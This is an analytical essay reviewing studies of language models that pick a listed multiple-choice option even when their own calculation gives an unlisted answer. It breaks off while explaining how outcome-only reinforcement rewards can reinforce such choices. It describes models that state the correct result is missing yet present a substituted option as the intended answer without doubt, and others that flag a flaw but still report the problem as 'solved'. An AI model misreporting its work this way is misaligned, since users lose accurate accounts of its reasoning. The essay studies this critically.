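The most serious gap is that Kim and Jung don't count how many of GPT-5-mini's roughly 137 invalid choices came after the model calculated an answer that matched no option. Both outputs they print show this mismatch, but they chose those outputs as illustrations. In some of the other cases, the model may have made a mistake the second time and arrived at a value that was on the list.

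Ordinary mistakes probably explain few of the 137. GPT-5-mini got 97.5 per cent of the original questions right in an average run and 95.5 per cent right in all three runs, so its answers barely varied. Removing the correct option could still have changed how it calculated, for example by leading it to redo the sum until the result matched an option.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have replicated Kim and Jung's test or published rates for the newest models on questions they had previously solved. Three studies from autumn 2026 come close. They removed or replaced the correct option and let the model decline to answer, but they report rates over all questions, so their results don't separate cases where the model didn't know the answer from cases where it knew the answer but still picked one of the options.

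Their figures still give a minimum for solved questions. Let *A* be the share of questions a model gets right when the correct option is present, and *R* the share on which it declines after the removal. Even if it declines only on questions it would have got right, at least *A* − *R* of the questions go from a right answer to a wrong selection. As a share of the questions it got right, that is

(*A* − *R*) / *A*.

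For GPT-5-mini in Kim and Jung's test, the minimum is (97.5 − 85.6) / 97.5, or 12.2 per cent, close to the 12.8 per cent they measured directly. The minimum is less useful for models that decline a lot anyway.

All three studies included Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows its results in per cent. I calculated the last column, assuming that the questions that lost their correct option were about as hard as the rest.

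| Test | Right when the correct option is present | Wrong selection after removal | Minimum on questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, short passages (RACE) | 96.3 | 10.0 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension, long articles (QuALITY) | 95.5 | 12.0 | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro with pooled options | 88.6 | 30.8 | 22 |
| US court holdings | 88.2 | 37.8 | 29 |
| Arctic research | 55.5 | 89.7 | 81 |

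The same Gemini model picked a wrong option between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so a single figure for how often it does this would mean very little.

The first three rows come from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, by Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). For the reading tests, they told the model to write "none" if the correct answer wasn't among the options. The model can check each option against the text, which probably helps. For MMLU-Pro, they merged the options of three questions into one list of 30, deleted one of the three correct answers and asked the model to match each question to an option or write "none". The longer list gives the model more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

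Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and asked them to choose what the earlier court had held. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with one from another case, and the model could answer that none of the holdings applied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding on 67.1 per cent of these questions and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 81.1 per cent. By the same calculation as before, the rates were at least 58 and 75 per cent, respectively, on questions the models would otherwise have got right. These are small, cheap models, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning setting above none.

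The Arctic questions come from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also tested larger models, all at high reasoning effort. The researchers used language models to write 194 questions from research papers, then made a second version of each by replacing the correct option with a fourth wrong one. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering". The paper reports a combined score for the two versions, and Gemini's accuracy, calculated from that score, is about 55.5 per cent.

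Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, but correcting for them lowers the minimum only from 81 to about 76 per cent, assuming the model guessed evenly among the four options whenever it didn't know. I'm more worried that some of the "wrong" options may be defensible, since no expert reviewed even a sample of the questions. The abstention option is also a poor fit for a model that knows the answer but can't find it among the options, because "I abstain from answering" doesn't mean that the listed answers are wrong.

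After the correct option was replaced, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1 per cent of the questions, Claude Fable 5.1 on 46.9 per cent and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 2.1 per cent. But Astra also abstained on 63.0 per cent when the correct option was there, so removing it raised Astra's rate by only 11.1 points, compared with 10.8 for Fable and 1.9 for Sol.

When the correct option was present, Astra answered 37 per cent of the time, and judging by the combined score, about nine in ten of those answers were right. If it had reliably rejected lists that lacked its answer, it should have almost stopped answering once the correct option was replaced, but it still picked an option 25.9 per cent of the time. Its high abstention rate therefore seems to reflect caution about hard questions more than an ability to notice that the answer is missing.

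For Sol, which almost never abstained, the minimum is about 96 per cent of the questions it got right.

Apart from some of the MMLU-Pro questions, none of these tests requires the kind of calculation in the series question. Two of the three studies also kept reasoning to a minimum, which may matter a great deal. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B made invalid choices on 8.6 per cent of solved mathematics questions. When Eltahir and colleagues switched it off, the model gave wrong answers to 91.6 per cent of the altered RACE questions and 97.5 per cent of the QuALITY ones. The subject and format changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is consistent with Kim and Jung's results without written working.

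Only one other recent study restricts its results to problems the model can solve, and it concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should complete with variants on which it should hold back. Across 17 models, the median agent failed to hold back on 41 per cent of the variants, even when only the pairs each model could solve were counted. These tasks have no answer options, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model picks the option nearest its calculated answer.

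## Does it help to warn the model or offer "none of the above"?

Warning the model and offering "none of the above" both usually help, but how much varies widely by model. The low rates in the previous section came from prompts that told the model what to do if every choice was wrong, and Kim and Jung found more wrong selections when the prompt only allowed abstention. People who paste a question into a chatbot rarely add such an instruction, so how models behave without one matters.

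*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares three prompts on the same multiple-choice questions about videos, after deleting the correct option from each question. The first prompt only asked for an answer, the second allowed the model to reply "none" if no option was correct, and the third listed "None of the above" as an option. The table shows the percentage of EgoSchema questions on which models rejected the options. EgoSchema is a set of questions about first-person videos.

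| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | No cue | Permission to reply "none" | "None of the above" listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 1.4 | 52.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74.6 | 1.6 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 66.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 26.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 79.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

Without a cue, the models almost never objected. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to a wrong answer on at least 98 per cent of the questions it had got right, as calculated with the previous section's formula, (*A* − *R*) / *A*. Listing "none of the above" worked better than giving the model permission to object for seven of the ten models tested, though often only slightly.

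Some models often replied with just a letter, which left little room for an objection, but longer replies didn't solve the problem. On another set of video questions, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to check each option step by step before answering. Its rejection rate rose from 16.2 to 49.9 per cent when the prompt allowed it to reply "none", but only from 0.7 to 4.4 per cent when the prompt gave no cue.

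These questions involve no calculation, so the results may not carry over to sums.

### A warning that contradicts the answer format

An older study, *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024), tested models on simple additions, 400 MMLU questions and 200 medical questions, each with two wrong options. The prompt for the additions said "Respond solely with A or B". One version added the warning "The answer may not be in the options", another added "You must choose exactly one option", and a third added nothing.

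A model scored a point if it objected that neither option was right or gave the correct answer even though it wasn't listed. In a control test, one of the two options was correct. The results for the additions follow, in per cent.

| Model | With the warning | Nothing added | Told to choose one | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
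| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| o1-mini | 39.0 | 41.8 | 18.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |

Góral and colleagues ran these tests in August 2024, and newer models have replaced all five, but the first two rows are still worth comparing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently add and reject both options, but it rejected them only after a warning. The same warning barely helped GPT-4o, which could add just as well.

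The warning kept the instruction to answer "solely with A or B" and didn't specify what to write if neither was right. GPT-4o followed the instruction literally. Kim and Jung's prompt avoids this conflict by allowing the model to reply ABSTAIN.

The exact wording of the prompt also affected scores more than it should if they measured only whether a model notices a missing answer. Llama 3.1 405B rejected the options more often when told to choose one than when given no extra instruction. When Góral and colleagues tried six ways of phrasing "Respond solely with A or B" on two-digit sums, it averaged 80.2 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the original phrase. For GPT-4o mini, the paper reports 58 per cent in its main table and 0.07 per cent in a later one for what seems to be the same prompt. Small differences between models in this study therefore mean little.

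Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer led to reported improvements of more than 85 per cent. The printed examples all use the sum 59 + 63, with 117 and 123 as the options. GPT-4o mini calculated 122 and wrote that it "is not one of the options". Claude 3 Haiku also calculated 122, but then wrote "Therefore, the answer is B. 123" without mentioning the mismatch. This is a clearer case of a concealed mismatch than GPT-5-mini's "closest choice" of 1.618.

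When models answered without written working, and so without a computed value, they showed little sign of choosing the nearest option. Three models picked the closer of the two wrong numbers in about 53 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Does alignment training make models worse at rejecting options?

Góral and colleagues argue that it can. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had further training. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards the kind of responses people prefer. The table gives percentage scores on the addition problems with nothing added to the prompt, followed in brackets by the scores with the warning.

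| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned only | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0 (100.0) | – | 16.0 (53.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 (49.0) | – | 0.0 (1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 (90.9) | – | 39.0 (88.2) |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0 (99.0) | 12.0 (30.0) | 100.0 (100.0) |

The Qwen rows fit the claim, but DeepSeekMath doesn't. Its score fell sharply after instruction tuning and then reached 100 per cent after RLHF, so alignment training as a whole can't be the cause. Qwen2.5-14B is a partial exception, because its base version did better on the additions but not on the MMLU questions.

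A bigger problem is that the scoring gives full credit to a model that ignores "Respond solely with A or B" and writes 122, whether or not it has looked at the options. Base models have had no training in following instructions, so they naturally answer this way. The control test can't detect when a model ignores the format, because the grading program accepted the correct number as well as the correct letter. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from failing to follow the format.

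But that probably isn't true of all of it. In the step-by-step example, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B wrote that 122 "is not listed among the options", which is a proper objection. It then invented and answered more questions, as base models tend to do. The score doesn't distinguish such objections from bare answers.

Three further experiments suggest that the tuned models often obeyed the format rather than failing to see the problem:

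- Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one, and it's hard to believe that either model took a noun for the sum of two numbers.
- In a test of deference to authority, they removed "Respond solely with A or B" from the prompt. The score rose from 9 to 84 per cent with no other instruction, and from 0 to 95 per cent when the prompt still demanded a choice.
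- They gave models 50 questions on which both options were unsafe or plainly bad advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o refused to choose on 88 per cent of them with no warning, although it had never rejected the options for a sum.

GPT-4o could therefore break the format, but it didn't when the only problem was a wrong sum. The warning scores also suggest that models can reject the options, since Qwen2.5-14B regained almost all of its lost score when told that the answer might be missing. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper makes: further training can make a model more likely to follow an instruction to choose, even when it could have rejected both options.

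### How people did on the same sums

Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people a quiz of 30 addition problems, three of which had no correct option. The questions included an instruction to choose A or B, but people typed their answers into a text box, so they could object or write the right number. On average, they answered 26.5 of the 27 ordinary questions correctly and, according to the paper, caught 2.02 of the 3 trick questions.

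That average conflicts with the paper's other figures. The paper reports that 14 people caught none of the trick questions and 15 missed just one. Even if the remaining 21 caught all three, the total would be 93, an average of 1.86. The paper also says that over 80 per cent of participants "struggled", which seems harsh. That figure appears to include everyone except the eight who got all 30 questions right, even people who missed a single trick question.

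Many people also pick a wrong option when a quiz tells them to choose, even on sums they can do. Góral and colleagues suspect that human raters pass this habit on to models. They checked 50 mathematical examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses, and found that over 40 per cent of the preferred responses were wrong. In one, the rater had preferred "Is that 3.16" to "3" as the square root of 9. But they didn't train a model on corrected data, so it remains a guess that such ratings affect whether models reject wrong options.

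### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Offering "none of the above" lets a model reject the other options and still answer with a letter, as the format requires, but many models avoid choosing it.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 28 models answer MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, average accuracy fell from 73.8 to 35.0 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, average accuracy fell only to 67.4 per cent.

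Tam and colleagues report a much smaller fall in college mathematics (18 per cent) than in business ethics (66 per cent). They suggest that calculating an answer makes it easier to notice that the correct option is missing. Unsuitable questions may also contribute. For example, removing "a fetus" from the options in a question about stages of development makes "an embryo" a tempting answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but people agreed with its decisions on only 72.4 per cent of a 200-question sample.

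Training can reduce the problem. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above", sometimes as the right answer and sometimes as a wrong one. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They fine-tuned the comparison model on ordinary questions only. Results are in per cent.

| MMLU questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with "None of the above" |
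|---|---|---|
| Standard options | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 |

Part of the improvement came from the model choosing the option more often, which also lowered its score where the option was wrong, as the last row shows. But that loss was 9 points, compared with a gain of 29 where the option was right, so the model also became better at distinguishing the two cases. The same trade-off appeared on GPQA, a harder science benchmark that wasn't part of the training, with a gain of 21 points and a loss of 9.

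*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) made the same kind of replacement in MMLU and in a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. The relative drop (lost accuracy divided by original accuracy) ranged from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-70B to 92.5 per cent for a small Gemma-based model, both on the English version of the private questions.

The relative drop can make weak models look better than they are. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the third-smallest drop on the English MMLU questions, smaller than GPT-4o's, because its accuracy fell from only 40 per cent to 29, and random guessing would give about 25. OpenAI's o3-mini had a larger relative drop than DeepSeek-R1-70B on both English sets, but it was more accurate both before and after the replacement.

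Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models recall answers they have seen before instead of reasoning. Replacing the right answer stops a model from recognising it, but also requires the model to choose a phrase it may have learned to avoid. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

### A listed answer has a history of its own

"None of the above" is common in exams, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues suspect models have learned that it is seldom correct. They didn't check this against training data, but some scores are hard to explain otherwise. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the option on only 9 per cent of the altered English MMLU questions, well below the rate for random guessing.

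Models can also be biased towards "none of the above". In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave models the answer options without the question. One option stated that no other option was correct, and it was right a quarter of the time. Reasoning models chose it 55.8 per cent of the time and other models 30.1 per cent. In their chains of thought, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question, to which "none of the above" would be a typical answer. The models had no question to solve, so they can't have chosen this option because a calculated answer was missing from the others.

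The wording of the option matters too, as Song and colleagues found when they replaced "Something else". In Tam and colleagues' tests, changing "Answer not found" to "None of the above" raised accuracy from 13.4 to 32.3 per cent for a Llama 8B model and from 37.6 to 47.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini. A model that only compared its result with the list would do equally well with either phrase.

A high score with "none of the above" is weak evidence that a model would flag a mismatch unprompted. The option is a reminder that the other answers may all be wrong, and it gives the model a permitted way to reject them. The model can also get credit for choosing it even if its own calculation is wrong. To flag a mismatch when the option is absent, the model has to tell the reader about the problem without that prompt.

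A model can also say it can't answer a question and still choose a numerical answer in the same response. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary condition from a finance question and offered 10, 20, 30 and "None of the Above". GPT-5.1-mini wrote "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer" and chose 20.

### The cost of rejecting good options

A model that rejects too many answers can still do well on questions with no valid option, so a fair test also needs questions whose correct answer is listed. Eltahir and colleagues used both kinds. They compared their instruction to write "none" with an added option for when none of the listed answers was correct. The table shows the percentage results for QUALITY, the reading test with long articles.

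| Model | Wrong selection, instruction only | Wrong selection, printed option | Rejects although the answer is present, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0 | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.0 | 24.2 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2 | 44.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0 | 38.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 45.7 | 18.9 |

Printing "none of the above" as an option barely changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's result, but it cut the two Qwen models' wrong selections by more than half. Qwen3-8B rejected the listed answers on 54 per cent of the questions without a correct answer and 19 per cent of those with one, so it wasn't choosing the option indiscriminately. Eltahir and colleagues don't report false rejections for the instruction alone, so it's unclear how many of them the printed option caused.

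Whether the false rejections matter depends on how often answers are really missing. Let *m* be the share of questions without a correct option, *c* the share of those that the model rejects and *f* the share of sound questions that it wrongly rejects. The share of its rejections that are justified is

*mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

In this test, 40 per cent of the questions had no correct answer, and about 77 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's rejections were justified. If only 5 per cent of questions were faulty and the model behaved the same way, about 21 per cent of its rejections would be justified. An evaluator who used "none of the above" to find faulty questions in an ordinary benchmark would then get about four false alarms for every faulty question found.

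False rejections are rarer in some other tests. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how conversations continue, added "None of the above" to 300 questions that already had a correct answer. Models chose that option about a tenth as often as when it was right. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding the option to bird-identification questions lowered one model's accuracy from 61.4 to 55.7 per cent. The same study found near-perfect rejection when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, so a test with implausible options can make models look much more reliable than they are.

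### Reasoning models do better, but not reliably

DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' tests, were least affected by the replacement on average. Raman and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B used the rejection option selectively but still missed many cases, choosing it on 58 per cent of the questions where it was the correct answer and about 6 per cent of those where it was not. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, chose it on 36 per cent and 37 per cent respectively, so an evaluator could not tell from its choice whether the option was correct.

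The 2026 results are also mixed. On Wang and colleagues' EgoSchema questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models when it had a cue, but nearly as badly as the rest without one. Kim and Jung's prompts for the altered questions all mentioned ABSTAIN, and no study from 2026 seems to have compared all three situations on calculations with a current reasoning model. It is therefore unclear how often GPT-5-mini would have reported that 1.58198 wasn't listed if the prompt hadn't mentioned abstaining.

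## Why would a model trust the options over its own result?

A model may assume that the question is sound, so one of the options must be right and any result that isn't listed must be wrong or irrelevant. GPT-5-mini reasons much like this in Kim and Jung's graph question.

The question is how many points (vertices) a graph needs before it must contain either three that are all joined to one another (a clique of size 3) or two that aren't joined (an independent set of size 2). This number is called the Ramsey number R(3,2).

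Two joined vertices contain neither a clique of 3 nor an unjoined pair, so two vertices aren't enough. Among three vertices, either every pair is joined, which makes a clique of 3, or some pair is unjoined. So R(3,2) = 3.

GPT-5-mini gave this proof and selected 3 when it was on the list. After Kim and Jung deleted it, the model went through four steps:

1. It again found the correct result, R(3,2) = 3.
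2. It noticed the mismatch and wrote that 3 "is not among the choices".
3. It assumed that the question was sound. The output never states this, but its conclusion, "Given the provided choices, the intended answer must be 6", doesn't follow without it.
4. It substituted another problem, R(3,3), in which the independent set also has size 3. The answer to that is 6, which was listed.

R(3,3) = 6 is the best-known result of this kind. People often present it as a puzzle about a party, where any six people must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. If a 3 was misprinted as a 2, that would explain why 6 was on the list and 3 wasn't.

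But other misprints would explain other options equally well. If the 2 should have been a 4, the answer is 9. If the clique size is the misprint, almost any answer is possible, because R(*n*,2) = *n* by the same short proof. Each of the nine remaining options is the right answer to some version of the question with one number changed. The number 6 stands out because R(3,3) is famous. It was also on the original list, probably as a trap for people who confuse the two problems, so its presence is weak evidence of a misprint.

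### The case for doubting the calculation

Still, a mismatch doesn't prove that the options are wrong. The model may have made a mistake, the question may be defective, or the model may have read it differently than its author intended, for example by using different units. Song and colleagues found that in about 9 per cent of Llama 3 8B's faulty multiple-choice outputs, the model calculated correctly but chose the wrong option. They attributed this to errors in converting decimals or units.

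An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the first two possibilities. Suppose that 1 per cent of questions have no valid option, that 3 per cent of the model's calculations are wrong, and that half of those wrong values match no option. In 10,000 questions, about 100 mismatches come from defective questions and about 150 from the model's own mistakes. The probability that a mismatch means a defective question is therefore

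0.01 / (0.01 + 0.015) = 40 per cent.

Based on these rates alone, a model should treat its own work as the more likely source of the mismatch. The right answer is on the list in the other 60 per cent of cases. If wrong answers aren't penalised, the model should guess, because abstaining can't earn a point.

If a second calculation caught 80 per cent of the mistakes (also an invented figure), only 30 of the 150 would remain, and the probability of a defective question would rise to 100/130, or 77 per cent. For a result as easy to prove as R(3,2) = 3, the chance of a mistake should be far below 3 per cent even before rechecking. If it were 0.1 per cent, the probability of a defective question would be 95 per cent.

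A penalty for wrong answers also weakens the case for guessing. Under Kim and Jung's main scoring rule, an option is worth guessing only if it has more than a one in five chance of being right. Even with a 60 per cent chance that the answer is on the list, a single option would need more than a third of that probability.

### What the options can tell a model

Trusting the options raises a model's score on most benchmarks. Raman and colleagues compared how the same models scored when they saw the options before reasoning and when they answered in free text. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options.

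Picking the nearest option explains part of this. Raman and colleagues found that in cases where a reasoning model answered correctly only with the options, it had picked the one closest to its result about 23 per cent of the time. They counted only cases that ended in a right answer, so the figure doesn't show how often picking the nearest option leads to a wrong one.

A model can also use the options to infer what a question was meant to ask. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options without the question, and some models tried to reconstruct it. When they then chose the right answer, their reconstruction matched the real question in meaning 83 per cent of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 77 per cent on MMLU. When they chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9 and 13 per cent.

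This gives some support to GPT-5-mini's attempt to work out what the author meant. But the models in that experiment had no question to read, while GPT-5-mini answered a different question from the one it was given, even though the original made sense as written.

Seeing the options can also worsen a model's reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did substantially better without options on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. When the options were present, these models often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to support one choice or another. But Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off did worse without the options, falling from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent.

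### How often the question really is defective

The invented 1 per cent is close to a real estimate. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of the whole benchmark was flawed, as follows.

| Flaw | Share of MMLU questions, per cent |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54 |
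| Wrong label | 1.42 |
| No correct option | 0.62 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 |

A model that calculates correctly is certain to find a mismatch only on the 0.62 per cent of questions with no correct option. When the label is wrong, the right answer may still be listed under another letter. Using 0.62 per cent instead of 1 per cent in the example lowers the probability that the question is defective from 40 to 29 per cent.

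How often a question has no correct option depends heavily on the subject. The experts found no such questions among the 300 they checked in elementary, high-school and college mathematics, but five among 100 in professional accounting. A rate of 5 per cent would raise the probability to 77 per cent. These rates are rough because the experts checked only 100 questions per subject.

Corrected benchmarks can still contain errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports further invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high-school mathematics, both of which other researchers had already revised.

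More recent audits suggest that when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the error is often in the key or the question. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, the physicists traced 18 of 22 failures to a defective question or reference answer, three to the grading and one to the model. On a benchmark of condensed matter theory, they had to repair 29 of 50 questions and discard another. The questions were all free-answer, so these results don't show how often a multiple-choice list lacks the right option.

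*From Small to Large* (2026) covers multiple-choice medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection and upheld 125. Most of the 612 were questions that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models had missed, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. On 94 of the questions all twelve missed, at least eight models gave the same answer, and the reviewer upheld the objection to the key for 59 of these. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the results.

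The more accurate a model is, the less reason it has to trust the options over its own result, because a mismatch is more likely to come from a faulty question. If a model miscalculates 0.5 per cent of the time and half of its wrong results match no option, 71 per cent of its mismatches on MMLU would come from faulty questions, even though only 0.62 per cent of MMLU questions lack a correct option.

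### A reason to guess is not a reason to stay silent

The reasons for guessing don't prevent a model from telling the reader about the mismatch. GPT-5-mini could have written: "The answer is 3, which is not listed. If the question meant an independent set of size 3, the answer is 6." It could then have selected 6 on a test that required a letter, without lowering its score. GPT-5-mini did disclose that 3 was missing, but it then presented 6 as the intended answer without expressing any doubt.

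The same thing happens without options. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang (2026) gave models mechanics problems and made some of them physically impossible by changing a value or an assumption. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved".

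These models rejected the other 78 without any warning that a problem might be flawed, so they don't always assume that a question is sound. Yang retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses "satisfice" for a related behavior, in which a model solves whatever part of an ill-posed question it can and treats that part as the intended task. In one example, the prompt wrongly equates quenching with tempering, two ways of heat-treating metal, and also asks about enthalpy. The model answers the enthalpy part and ignores the false statement.

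The defence also weakens when the prompt includes a warning that every option may be wrong, as Kim and Jung's did when GPT-5-mini chose 6. If that warning raised the model's estimate of the share of defective questions from 1 to 10 per cent, the probability in the example would rise from 40 per cent to nearly 90. Their models did make fewer invalid choices with the warning than with the scoring rule alone. This fits the idea that a model treats a question as sound until told otherwise, but that idea doesn't explain the invalid choices that remained.

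### Choosing the least wrong option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They propose that models rank the options and pick the best one without deciding whether it is correct. This explanation needs no assumption about the question's author. Such a model would do well whenever the right answer was listed. If someone removed that answer, the model would pick the next best option.

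Wang, Zhao and colleagues began with questions that a model had answered correctly in every possible order of the options, which rules out most lucky guesses. The questions came from MMLU and MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, and tested knowledge rather than calculation. The researchers then turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 27 per cent of the incorrect options and Llama 3 70B accepted 58 per cent, though both had always chosen the right answer from the full list.

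In another test, they replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told the models they could respond "no answer". GPT-4o gave that response on 59.5 per cent of the MMLU questions and 60.0 per cent of the medical ones, and GPT-4o mini on about a third of each. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The ranking idea also fits the results on questions the models had got wrong. When asked to mark every option they considered correct, the models included the right answer at least 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless text, the model switched to the right answer in 31 to 58 per cent of cases, so the right answer had often been its second choice.

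In four open models, confidence in a wrong option was 84 to 99 per cent as high as confidence in the right one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated the figure from wrong options that the model had accepted, which almost guaranteed that it would be fairly high.

In a newer test of how much models depend on weak alternatives, Eltahir and colleagues merged the option lists of different questions, so each answer had to compete with the other questions' options. This should hurt a model that picks the least implausible option but not one that recognises the right answer. On long reading passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. The longer list wasn't the cause, because no text model did worse than with the ordinary format when the added options were unrelated to the questions.

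Ranking therefore seems to explain much more of a weak model's score than a strong one's. But this comparison only covers questions whose right answer is among the options. Gemini may identify the right answer when it is listed but still choose the least wrong option when it isn't. When the researchers deleted some of the right answers from the merged lists, Gemini still picked an option for 17 per cent of the affected questions, even though it could write "none".

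### Telling the two explanations apart

Kim and Jung's two printed examples suggest different explanations. On the series question, GPT-5-mini chose the closest number and wrote nothing about what the author intended, which looks like ranking. On the graph question, the numbers closest to 3 were 2 and 4, but the model chose 6, which looks more like an attempt to repair the question.

The written reasoning can't establish why a model trusted the options, though. A model could favour 6 because it often appears alongside Ramsey numbers, then justify the choice by writing about what the question's author intended. Changing the test would be more informative.

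| Change to the test | If the model trusts the question | If the model ranks the options |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that 1, 10 or 50 per cent of questions have no right answer | It selects an option less often as the share rises | The share makes little difference |
| Confirm that its calculated value is correct | It selects an option less often | It still takes the best one listed |
| Remove 6 from the graph question as well as 3 | It abstains more often, since no famous related result remains | It takes the next best option |
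| Ask separately whether 6 answers the question as written | It answers no | It often answers yes |

A mixture of the two is also possible. A model might rank the options first and reject the best one only if it falls below a minimum plausibility. That would fit the bird-identification test, in which models almost always rejected options from unrelated subjects but had more trouble rejecting plausible ones. It would also fit Wilcox and colleagues' results, in which replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. However, their Arctic questions were hard, so in many cases the model may not have known the right answer.

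## How does training reward a selection that the working does not support?

A model that treats the question as sound and a model that ranks the options will both pick a letter when their calculated answer isn't listed. Training can strengthen either habit, because a common method for training reasoning models bases the reward on the letter without checking the working.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so on a multiple-choice question, a response gets 1 if its letter matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) describes one version of this reward. If the program can't extract an answer, the response gets 0, so a response that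 says "none of these options is right" scores no higher than one that picks a wrong letter.

### Four responses to one question

A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of the text in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

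Suppose that a model in training answers the original series question, which lists 1.581, four times. These responses are invented.

| Response | Computed value | Final selection | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 1.58198 | 1.581 | 1 | +1 |
| Lucky guess | 1.562, after a slip | 1.581, as the closest option | 1 | +1 |
| Consistent error | 1, after leaving out the terms 1/eⁿ | 1.000 | 0 | −1 |
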